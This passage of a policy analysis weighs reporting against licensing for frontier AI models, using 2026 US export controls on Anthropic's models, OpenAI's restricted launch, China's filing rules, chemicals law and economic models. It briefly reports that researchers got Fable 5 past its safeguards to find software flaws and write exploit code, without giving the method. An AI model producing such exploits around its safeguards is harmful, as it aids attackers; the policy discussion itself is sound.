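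Incident reporting also works badly for open-weight models. Khan notes that a developer can't observe what happens to such a model after release, so the developer may have nothing to report even if people are misusing the model.

For open-weight models, a government therefore has to act before publication. A duty of care or a ban on unreasonable risk applies by then, but relies on the developer to judge the risk honestly. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order in time, but the FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its transparency report and its weights on the same day. Congress could require developers to submit test results and give a few weeks' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights. This would be a waiting period, not a licence, and would give the Secretary a chance to use the emergency power before the weights are public.

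## Do reporting and voluntary review turn into licensing in practice?

McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. A sceptic might give more weight to their list of policies the registry could help enforce, which includes licences, compulsory outside evaluations and on-off switches.

The denial and the sceptic's fear can both be right, because McKernon and colleagues are describing their own intentions but would not be running the registry. Later officials might start treating acceptance of a filing as permission, which is roughly what happened in China. Legislators might replace the reporting law with a stricter one, as the US Congress did for chemicals in 2016. Or a government might enforce a voluntary scheme by threatening to use another law, as the Trump administration did in summer 2026.

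### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder than the "proven safe" requirement Kevin Hassett had described in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily have a model assessed, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

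The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" scheme, or any other requirement for permission to release a model. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Trump declined to create a new licensing power, but he did not tell agencies to refrain from using their old ones. Another section preserves every power that agencies already had, and a third provision prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court.

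Lawyers and analysts disagreed about what the order would do. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. The Congressional Research Service worried in July that major developers might decline to take part. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that it really created an involuntary pre-approval system, as he recalls in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

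### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

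Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that people could get around the safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On Friday 12 June, after several tense calls between Anthropic and officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

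The government's stated reason was national security. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. It also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls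 on Anthropic*.

Anthropic had also given officials some reason to worry. It had described Mythos as too dangerous for a broad release, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says Anthropic wrote "the legal predicate" itself and treated it as branding.

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model within 90 minutes and gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. But other sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials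 had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. If so, the technique gave a hacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government kept its evidence private, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weakness was.

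On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. These promises resemble the conditions a regulator might attach to a licence, except that no statute limited what officials could ask for.

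### An old law with a new use

The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under the Act, the Commerce Department can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model.

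Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do take part in reviewing ordinary applications for export licences. Anthropic also had little prospect of a quick appeal, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. A company has to argue instead that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

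Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. It regulates who may receive a technology, so Lutnick could require licences for foreigners but could not simply order Anthropic to repair its safeguards. Under the letter's terms, a British hospital would lose access while an American criminal would keep it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. Nolan reports that politicians in Britain and France responded by calling for their countries to rely less on American AI.

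### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one.

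OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". It accepted the limits because it thought they were the fastest way to a full release.

The government gave OpenAI a "green light" on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. Before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, negotiated with Lutnick and Bessent, and the company made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

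OpenAI had no known legal duty to wait, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market in an afternoon. Officials also made the threat fairly clear. One told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in the June order.

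### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary process. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished but would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials met with AI companies the next day. They planned to exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

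*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, adds that only the companies at the White House meeting would learn the details, and that no single department or official was in charge. It quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" because a company can't really refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards it used.

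The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). So when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public could not look up the rules for reviewing such models.

The system also has large gaps. The order defines covered models by their hacking ability, so the 10 March biological weapons finding in the running example would not bring a model into the process. The system also exempts open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Officials could reply that open models are still worse at hacking than closed ones, but that may not last.

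### Is this licensing?

Only the letter of 12 June legally required a licence, and it covered two models and one group of users. No published rule requires a developer to get the government's consent before releasing a new model. But a developer that expects an export control letter within days of an unapproved release will behave much as if such a rule existed.

Three critics with quite different politics reached this conclusion. Ball wrote on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He was about to join OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he had an interest in the outcome.

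In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main concern is how a president could abuse the power. In its hypothetical examples, a president secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holds back a model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

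The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an "FDA for AI" but considers the informal system worse in some ways. A drug regulator works under a statute, gives reasons and lets companies appeal. In this case, Anthropic had to negotiate privately, and the public learned about the alleged weakness from the press.

### Did politics affect the decision?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused Pentagon contract terms allowing the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of being "woke", denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls.

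The administration restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, and Lutnick withdrew the controls once Anthropic had a fix. Both are some evidence for his denial. But OpenAI received a request after a month of discussion, while Anthropic received an order after a day of phone calls. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic, or simply that Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't. The evidence is consistent with a real security concern, hostility or both.

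If a law required the government to publish its reasons, other people could at least compare the two decisions. They could ask why a weakness in Fable 5 justified a worldwide ban when, according to Anthropic, older models could do the same things.

### Is the problem licensing, or the lack of a law?

A well-drafted statute would have made most of the problems in June less likely. Anthropic didn't know what standard its model had failed. The letter contained no specific evidence and set no date for a decision on lifting the controls. If Anthropic's account is correct, officials had approved the release and then reversed their decision three days later.

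A formal licence would have offered some protection against that reversal. American agencies normally have to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence, although they can skip this when public safety requires it. Anthropic had only an informal approval that it couldn't enforce. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would provide a written finding, deadlines and a hearing without requiring every developer to get a licence.

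Anthropic draws a similar distinction. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and says the June order did not follow such a process.

But the episode also counts somewhat against licensing. An official who wants to harm a company with an export control letter has to act visibly. Anthropic announced the order within hours, members of Congress demanded explanations and foreign governments complained. Under a licensing law, the official could do the same harm quietly by delaying an application or asking for one more test. A statute can require deadlines and reasons, but the official can usually find another technical question to ask. Licensing would also give officials this opportunity with every new frontier model.

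The June events therefore support having a statute more strongly than they count against licensing. They also suggest that the choice between reporting and licensing may matter less than it seems if other laws already let the government stop a release. A country whose only AI law requires reporting could still end up with the system the United States had in July.

In one important respect, the episode doesn't fit the "foot in the door" theory. The Commerce Department didn't get its power from the voluntary review, and the warning came from Amazon rather than from anything Anthropic had filed. Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if Trump had never signed the order. The order gave companies a process to follow if they wanted to avoid such a letter.

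The controls may also have damaged reporting. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks before the launch, but that didn't protect it from the controls. A registry depends on developers describing their models' dangers frankly, and they will be more reluctant to do so if they might lose a product as a result.

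### China's move from filing to registration before launch

China's algorithm filing system became stricter while keeping the same name. Rules that took effect in March 2022 require companies to file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. McKernon and colleagues describe the filing as basic. It contains the provider's name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. Companies submit it within ten days after launch, so the product is already available when the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, looks at the form.

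China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilize the public. In practice, the regulator has expected companies to complete a new and more demanding registration before opening a service to the public. Baidu had been testing its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with a limited group since March 2023. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, once it had official clearance, and several competitors did the same.

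| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI registration |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | Within ten days after launch | Before public launch |
| **What the company submits** | Basic facts and a self-assessment | A security assessment, including details of training data and test results |
| **What officials do** | Mostly check that the filing is complete | Review the assessment and may test the model |
| **If officials don't respond** | The service is already running | The company keeps waiting |

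Both systems use the Chinese word *bei'an*, which means putting something on record. Chinese law has a different word for a licence, and the 2023 measures don't use it for this registration. But if a company can't launch until officials accept its filing, it needs their permission in practice.

The Chinese criteria are at least public. A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When they test a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A company can run these tests itself and have a good idea of whether it will pass, which Anthropic could not do in June.

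However, the standard's first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Clear criteria make approval more predictable, but approval still depends on politics if the criteria are political.

Chinese companies have still released many services under this system. The regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. Another 105 applications had gone through a simpler local procedure for products built on an already registered model. These totals don't include services that companies delayed, changed or abandoned.

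China is weak evidence about what would happen in a democracy. The Cyberspace Administration already had broad control over online content, and a Chinese company has little chance of persuading a court to hold the agency to the text of a rule. But the case does show how a regulator can turn a filing into an approval, without renaming it or needing a new licensing law, if it can refuse filings and companies have to wait for acceptance.

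### American chemicals: forty years of notice, then approval

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a closer comparison, because Congress wrote it and companies could go to court over it. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The EPA could extend its review to 180 days. If the EPA took no action by then, the company could start production.

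Companies had to include any existing safety tests in the notice, but they didn't have to run new ones. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could demand tests, but it generally first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without test data. An AI registry that collected only existing evaluations could have the same problem.

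Even so, the notices had some effect. The GAO found that of the roughly 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, the EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500, or about 11%. In many of those cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials indicated that they planned to impose controls. A regulator with a waiting period and a credible power to intervene can therefore influence companies without approving every product.

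Congress changed the system in June 2016 with an amendment that passed the House 403 to 12. The EPA now has to make a finding on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can begin production. Otherwise the agency must restrict or ban the chemical, and the company can't start production until the agency has acted.

The law kept the 90-day limit, with extensions to 180 days, but a company can no longer start production just because the agency misses the deadline. The company gets its application fee back and has to keep waiting.

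Reviews soon fell behind, and by early 2017 about 600 cases were pending, roughly twice the usual number. The EPA brought the total back to normal that summer, but it kept missing the 90-day deadline for individual chemicals. In 2023, the GAO reported that since the change, the agency had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews on time.

The new requirement explains only part of this delay. The 2016 law also made each review more thorough, and the GAO attributed missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning. Before 2016, a late review could leave the public exposed to a chemical that nobody had properly assessed. Under the new requirement, a late review keeps the company waiting, even if its chemical is harmless or safer than the one it would replace.

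The chemicals law became a licensing law, as a critic of AI registries might predict, but this took 40 years and happened because elected legislators voted for it almost unanimously. If voters learn from decades of experience that notices are too weak and their representatives tighten the law, the system is working as it should. The fear that reporting is a "foot in the door" for licensing is more convincing when officials make the change themselves, without new legislation.

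### What would keep a reporting law from becoming a licence?

All three systems became stricter but kept their mild-sounding names, or at least their old procedures. The White House still calls its framework voluntary, Chinese companies still submit filings, and American chemical companies still send a notice.

They also differ in who made the change.

| | US frontier models | Generative AI in China | New chemicals in the US |
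|---|---|---|---|
| **Original arrangement** | Voluntary review | Filing after launch | Notice and a 90-day wait |
| **Later arrangement** | Government clearance for some of the strongest models | Registration before launch | A finding on every chemical |
| **Who changed it** | Officials, with export controls and requests | The regulator, with new rules and practice | Congress |
| **Time it took** | Ten days | About 17 months | 40 years |
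| **Are the criteria public?** | No | Yes | Yes, but broad |

Change was slowest where a statute determined what happened if the regulator did nothing. The EPA had no authority to make companies wait for a favourable finding until Congress granted it. An equivalent law for a registry would make registration effective as soon as a developer submitted a complete form, and would allow only the legislature to change that rule. The old chemicals law lasted through seven presidencies, but three cases are too few to prove that such a law for a registry would last.

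A disclaimer like the one in Trump's order would also need to cover the whole government. It could forbid every agency from using any power to delay a model's release, except through one emergency procedure set out in the statute. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive emergency procedure moves in this direction, but it covers only imminent catastrophic risks. Lutnick justified his letter by the risk that foreign militaries would get the models. A future secretary might argue that this is a different kind of risk from those the Act covers, and that the export laws still apply. Congress could close this gap by requiring any export control on a frontier model to meet the same evidence standards and deadlines as the emergency procedure.

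Congress could also limit what officials may do with the reports. American pilots can report their own safety mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator can't use those reports to punish them unless the reports involve an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's filings away from officials who handle export controls and government contracts. It would need an exception for the emergency procedure, because otherwise the government might know about the finding of 10 March and be unable to act on it.

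A statute could require the government to publish any order restricting a model, along with its reasons, within a few days, leaving out details that would help attackers. It could also give the developer a fast hearing before a judge who could examine the secret evidence. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever law the government uses, and possibly a power for Congress to overturn the restriction. These protections would have helped Anthropic.

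They would have done much less for OpenAI, which received a request it didn't feel able to refuse rather than an order. A court can't easily review a request that the company has accepted. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release and report it to a congressional committee within a week. An administration could still apply pressure, but the pressure would be harder to hide, and Congress could see whether officials had treated two competitors differently.

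## Under what conditions is approval worth its cost?

Even a licensing law that officials never misused would delay some harmless models and wrongly block others. It is worth having only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh those delays and mistakes. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s, though they have mostly compared regulation with lawsuits rather than licences with reports.

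### Shavell's four conditions

The classic analysis is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983; final version 1984). Shavell asks when society should control a risk through liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, and when it should regulate their behaviour beforehand. His answer depends on four conditions, which the last column of the table applies to frontier AI.

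| Condition | Regulation looks better when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | The regulator understands the risk as well as the company does | Developers know their own models best, but a government may know more about weapons and foreign hackers |
| **Ability to pay** | The harm could exceed the company's assets | True of a catastrophe, but not of most accidents |
| **Chance of a lawsuit** | Victims may not be able to trace the harm or prove who caused it | An attack that used a copied model could be hard to trace |
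| **Administrative cost** | Checking companies costs less than suing them | There are few developers to check, but the government has to check them even if nothing goes wrong |

The second and third conditions favour regulation for the worst risks, while the first favours liability. But a reporting law weakens the first condition's case for liability, because it gives the regulator some of what the developer knows. Reporting can therefore improve a later licensing system as well as serve as an alternative to one.

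The fourth condition could favor either approval or lawsuits. Lawsuits cost nothing if no harm occurs, but they are expensive when they happen. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works through the first three conditions mathematically. A company can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, a(x). An accident does harm h. The company has assets y, and the chance that victims sue is q. Under liability, the company chooses x to minimise

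x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

Society would want the company to minimise x + a(x) × h. The company spends too little on care if it expects to pay less than h, either because victims might not sue or because the harm exceeds its assets, as in the earlier $20 trillion example.

Under regulation, every company must meet the same standard before it can operate. The regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets the standard for the average company. Safer companies spend too much on precautions and riskier ones spend too little.

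In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. The table shows what happens as companies become poorer and harder to sue.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool on its own | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
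| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both tools works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because the riskier companies, which have more to fear from lawsuits, will exceed it anyway. In the third row the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that adding liability makes no difference.

For AI, this supports adding a modest standard to liability for ordinary accidents, and it fits the earlier argument that liability can't deal with catastrophes. It doesn't show that the regulation should be a licence. Shavell largely assumes that companies meet the standard, so we can't use the model to judge whether an official needs to check compliance before release.

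### Comparing approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds the question of timing. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. The company pays for tests before release, and everyone sees the results. After release, more evidence arrives at no extra cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

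An ideal planner would choose three levels of confidence that the product is good. It would release the product once confidence reached the highest level and abandon it if confidence fell to the lowest. After release, it would withdraw the product if confidence fell to the middle level. An unregulated company would skip the tests, release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad.

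Henry and colleagues then compare three ways of changing the company's behaviour. The results depend heavily on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company, which economists call a positive externality.

- **Liability.** If the company keeps the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one leads it to the planner's choices. If other people share the benefit, full liability makes the company give up on promising products too easily. The best charge is then lower than the harm, and even so the company tests too little.
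- **Withdrawal.** If a regulator can order products off the market, the company will do some testing however much it costs, because a product with barely acceptable evidence could be withdrawn almost at once. It also perseveres with a doubtful product for longer than it would under liability, since it doesn't have to pay for the harm.
- **Approval.** Here the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, while the company decides how long to keep testing. This works better than liability alone when much of the benefit goes to other people.

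Henry and colleagues conclude that when the benefit to others is large enough, the regulator should approve products on weaker evidence than the planner would want and drop liability altogether. A stricter regulator would discourage companies from testing useful products. When the benefit to others is smaller, the regulator should use the planner's standards and keep some liability, so that companies don't spend too long testing poor products.

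Henry and colleagues think real regulators follow this pattern. They cite a 2015 audit that found one aircraft manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. After the 737 MAX crashes, that looks more like a regulator relying too much on the company than a sensible balance.

Frontier models probably create large benefits for people other than their developers, which would favour lenient approval. But the main version of the model assumes that harm builds up gradually and stops when the product leaves the market. That is reasonable for a drug with side effects, but not for a single catastrophic attack or for published weights. The model also assumes that the regulator wants the best for society, and leaves out the difficulty of acquiring expertise and resisting industry influence.

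Henry and colleagues assume that everyone sees the test results, so they compare approval with other powers in a world that already has full reporting. This is the assumption that matters most for the choice between reporting and licensing, because it means their results can't support licensing as a replacement for reporting.

A release can also be reversible but expensive to undo. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as whether to let two companies merge, and works out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider them. Such a promise would be risky for an AI model, which can gain untested abilities after approval.

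### Recent models of AI regulation

Two recent models deal with AI more directly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a regulator that doesn't know how risky each developer believes its own system to be. In this model, taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does, as economists often recommend, falls short of the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks. An optimistic developer may go ahead where a cautious one would wait.

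Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. A system either goes straight to release or enters a sandbox, where developers can test it under controlled conditions. Depending on the test results, the developer then releases the system or has to withdraw it. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society.

An earlier version of the paper was less favourable to approval. In it, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm they caused. Both versions rely on tests that reduce uncertainty about harm, and evaluators can currently provide such tests for only some dangers.

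Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask whether the company or the regulator should look for harm. In their model, the company has limited resources, so the more it devotes to looking for harm, the less likely it is to produce anything that works. The regulator can investigate only after release. The efficient solution assigns most of the searching to whichever side can do it at lower cost.

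But Figueroa and colleagues also find that when the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently after release, companies stop looking for dangers. The regulator needs proof of harm to impose a fine, so if the regulator would otherwise leave the product on sale, a company that finds and discloses a danger only exposes itself to a fine. Competition makes each company search less, although total effort can rise because more companies are searching.

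A company has a reason to investigate if the regulator can ban a product without proof of harm, provided that fines for a known harm still leave the company some profit. This is an argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does. The regulator in the model never acts before release, though, so the model doesn't test licensing directly. Figueroa and colleagues also focus on products that companies can't easily modify, whereas an AI developer can often add a safeguard.

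### An illustrative test

A much simpler calculation can show which facts matter most. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. It compares a reporting law, under which the government can act after release, with a law that also requires approval beforehand. The test uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance that a model is dangerous.
- H is the harm a dangerous model does if nothing stops it.
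- s is the share of dangerous models that the review catches.
- r is the share of the harm that action after a report averts.
- D is the cost of waiting for a decision.
- f is the share of safe models that the review wrongly blocks.
- B is the loss from each safe model it blocks.

Under reporting alone, the expected harm from each model is p × (1 − r) × H. Approval prevents a share s of that harm. In return, every model has to wait, and a safe model has a chance f of never reaching the market. Approval therefore adds value when

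p × s × (1 − r) × H > D + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and each of those would do $10 billion of harm. The review catches half of them, and action after a report would avert 60% of the harm. Waiting costs $30 million. The review wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, at a loss of $100 million each.

The gain from approval is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 billion, or $20 million per model. The cost is $30 million + 0.99 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $39.9 million. Reporting is therefore the better choice, because approval costs $19.9 million more than it gains.

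Because dangerous models are rare in this example, most of the models the regulator blocks are safe. Out of 1,000 models, it would block five of the ten dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones.

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's weights, so that action after a report averts none of the harm and r is zero. The gain from approval rises to $50 million and the cost stays at $39.9 million, so approval is worth its cost. In practice, a government could still avert some of the harm, for example by warning companies to repair their software. Approval would remain the better choice as long as such measures averted less than about 20% of the harm.

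### Changing the numbers

The table changes one or two numbers at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumptions | Gain from approval | Cost of approval | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original numbers** | $20 million | $39.9 million | Reporting |
| **Review catches every dangerous model** | $40 million | $39.9 million | Approval, barely |
| **Harm is $50 billion** | $100 million | $39.9 million | Approval |
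| **Published weights** | $50 million | $39.9 million | Approval |
| **Published weights, review catches 30%** | $30 million | $39.9 million | Reporting |
| **Published weights, harm is $1 billion** | $5 million | $39.9 million | Reporting |
| **Published weights, waiting costs $300 million** | $50 million | $309.9 million | Reporting |

In the second row, action after reports already averts most of the harm, leaving only $40 million per model for approval to prevent. Even a review that caught every dangerous model would barely pay for itself unless it also became faster or blocked fewer safe models.

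A stricter review can usually catch more dangerous models, but it will also block more safe ones. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 30% of safe ones. Approval's advantage then doubles from about $10 million to $20 million for an open-weight model, while its disadvantage grows from about $20 million to $28 million for a model that the developer can switch off. A regulator would therefore have reason to be stricter with open-weight models, whereas the White House plans to exempt them.

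The cost of waiting could easily be higher than $30 million. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's revenue, a 30-day delay postponed about $550 million in sales, so $30 million is less than two days of sales. Society loses less than the company, because customers can use an older model or a competitor's while they wait. But if the cost were $300 million, approval for published weights would be worth its cost only if a dangerous model did more than $62 billion of harm.

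Small changes in p matter too. With the original numbers, approval becomes the better choice if about 2% of models are dangerous rather than 1%. For published weights, the threshold is about 0.8%. No evaluator can estimate the share of dangerous models that precisely.

A regulator may, however, know much more about a particular model. After the test results of 10 March in the running example, an official might put the chance that the model is dangerous at 50%. Reviewing it would then bring a gain of $1 billion, even if the developer could switch it off later, at a cost of $35 million. Requiring approval only for models with alarming results would avoid most of the cost of reviewing safe ones, but it would work only if developers ran the tests and reported the results before release.

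The formula also assumes that action after a report works equally well against the models a review would catch and those it would miss. But a test result that would lead an official to refuse a licence might also lead one to act soon after release under a reporting law. If the dangers that a review catches are also the easiest to deal with after release, the formula overstates the gain from approval.

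### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but Carpenter and Ezell expect a regulator's veto to lead to more testing, which might lead developers to submit fewer dangerous models. If approval halved the chance that a model was dangerous, the gain in the original example would rise from $20 million to $30 million, still less than the cost. Deterrence would change the result only if the gain and the cost were already close. Reporting may also deter some developers.

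Learning from reports could strengthen the case for either system. Officials learn more about which test results predict real harm from every model on the market, and they lose that evidence when they block a model. But they can also use what they learn to improve later reviews. If reports on earlier models helped officials catch 80% of dangerous models instead of 50%, without blocking more safe ones, the gain from requiring approval for published weights would rise from $50 million to $80 million.

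The formula also assumes that officials block safe models only by mistake. If political refusals doubled the share of safe models blocked to 20%, the cost of approval would rise to $49.8 million and eliminate almost all of its advantage for published weights. The calculation would also leave out some of the damage, such as a developer changing what its model tells voters in order to please the government.

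Honest officials may be too cautious as well. The public can see the harm from a model that officials should have refused, but rarely learns what it lost from one they should have approved. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) shows that a regulator who expects to be judged this way may limit or delay approval even when no new evidence is expected. D and f may therefore be higher than a careful planner would expect.

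The hardest part is estimating H. The formula needs both a probability and a dollar value, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to the worst AI harms. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 trillion disaster, with the other numbers unchanged, the gain from approval is $4 billion, about 100 times the cost. A review that caught only one dangerous model in 200 would pay for itself. Anyone who assumes a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any licensing system.

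Multiplying harm by probability also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a smaller loss that is certain. Many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which society might never recover, but the formula has no term for that extra amount.

Legislators could instead use the formula to find how large the harm would have to be for approval to be worth its cost. With the original numbers, the threshold is about $20 billion for a model that its developer can switch off and $8 billion for one with published weights. Experts might agree on whether a model could plausibly do that much damage, even if they couldn't agree on how much it would do.
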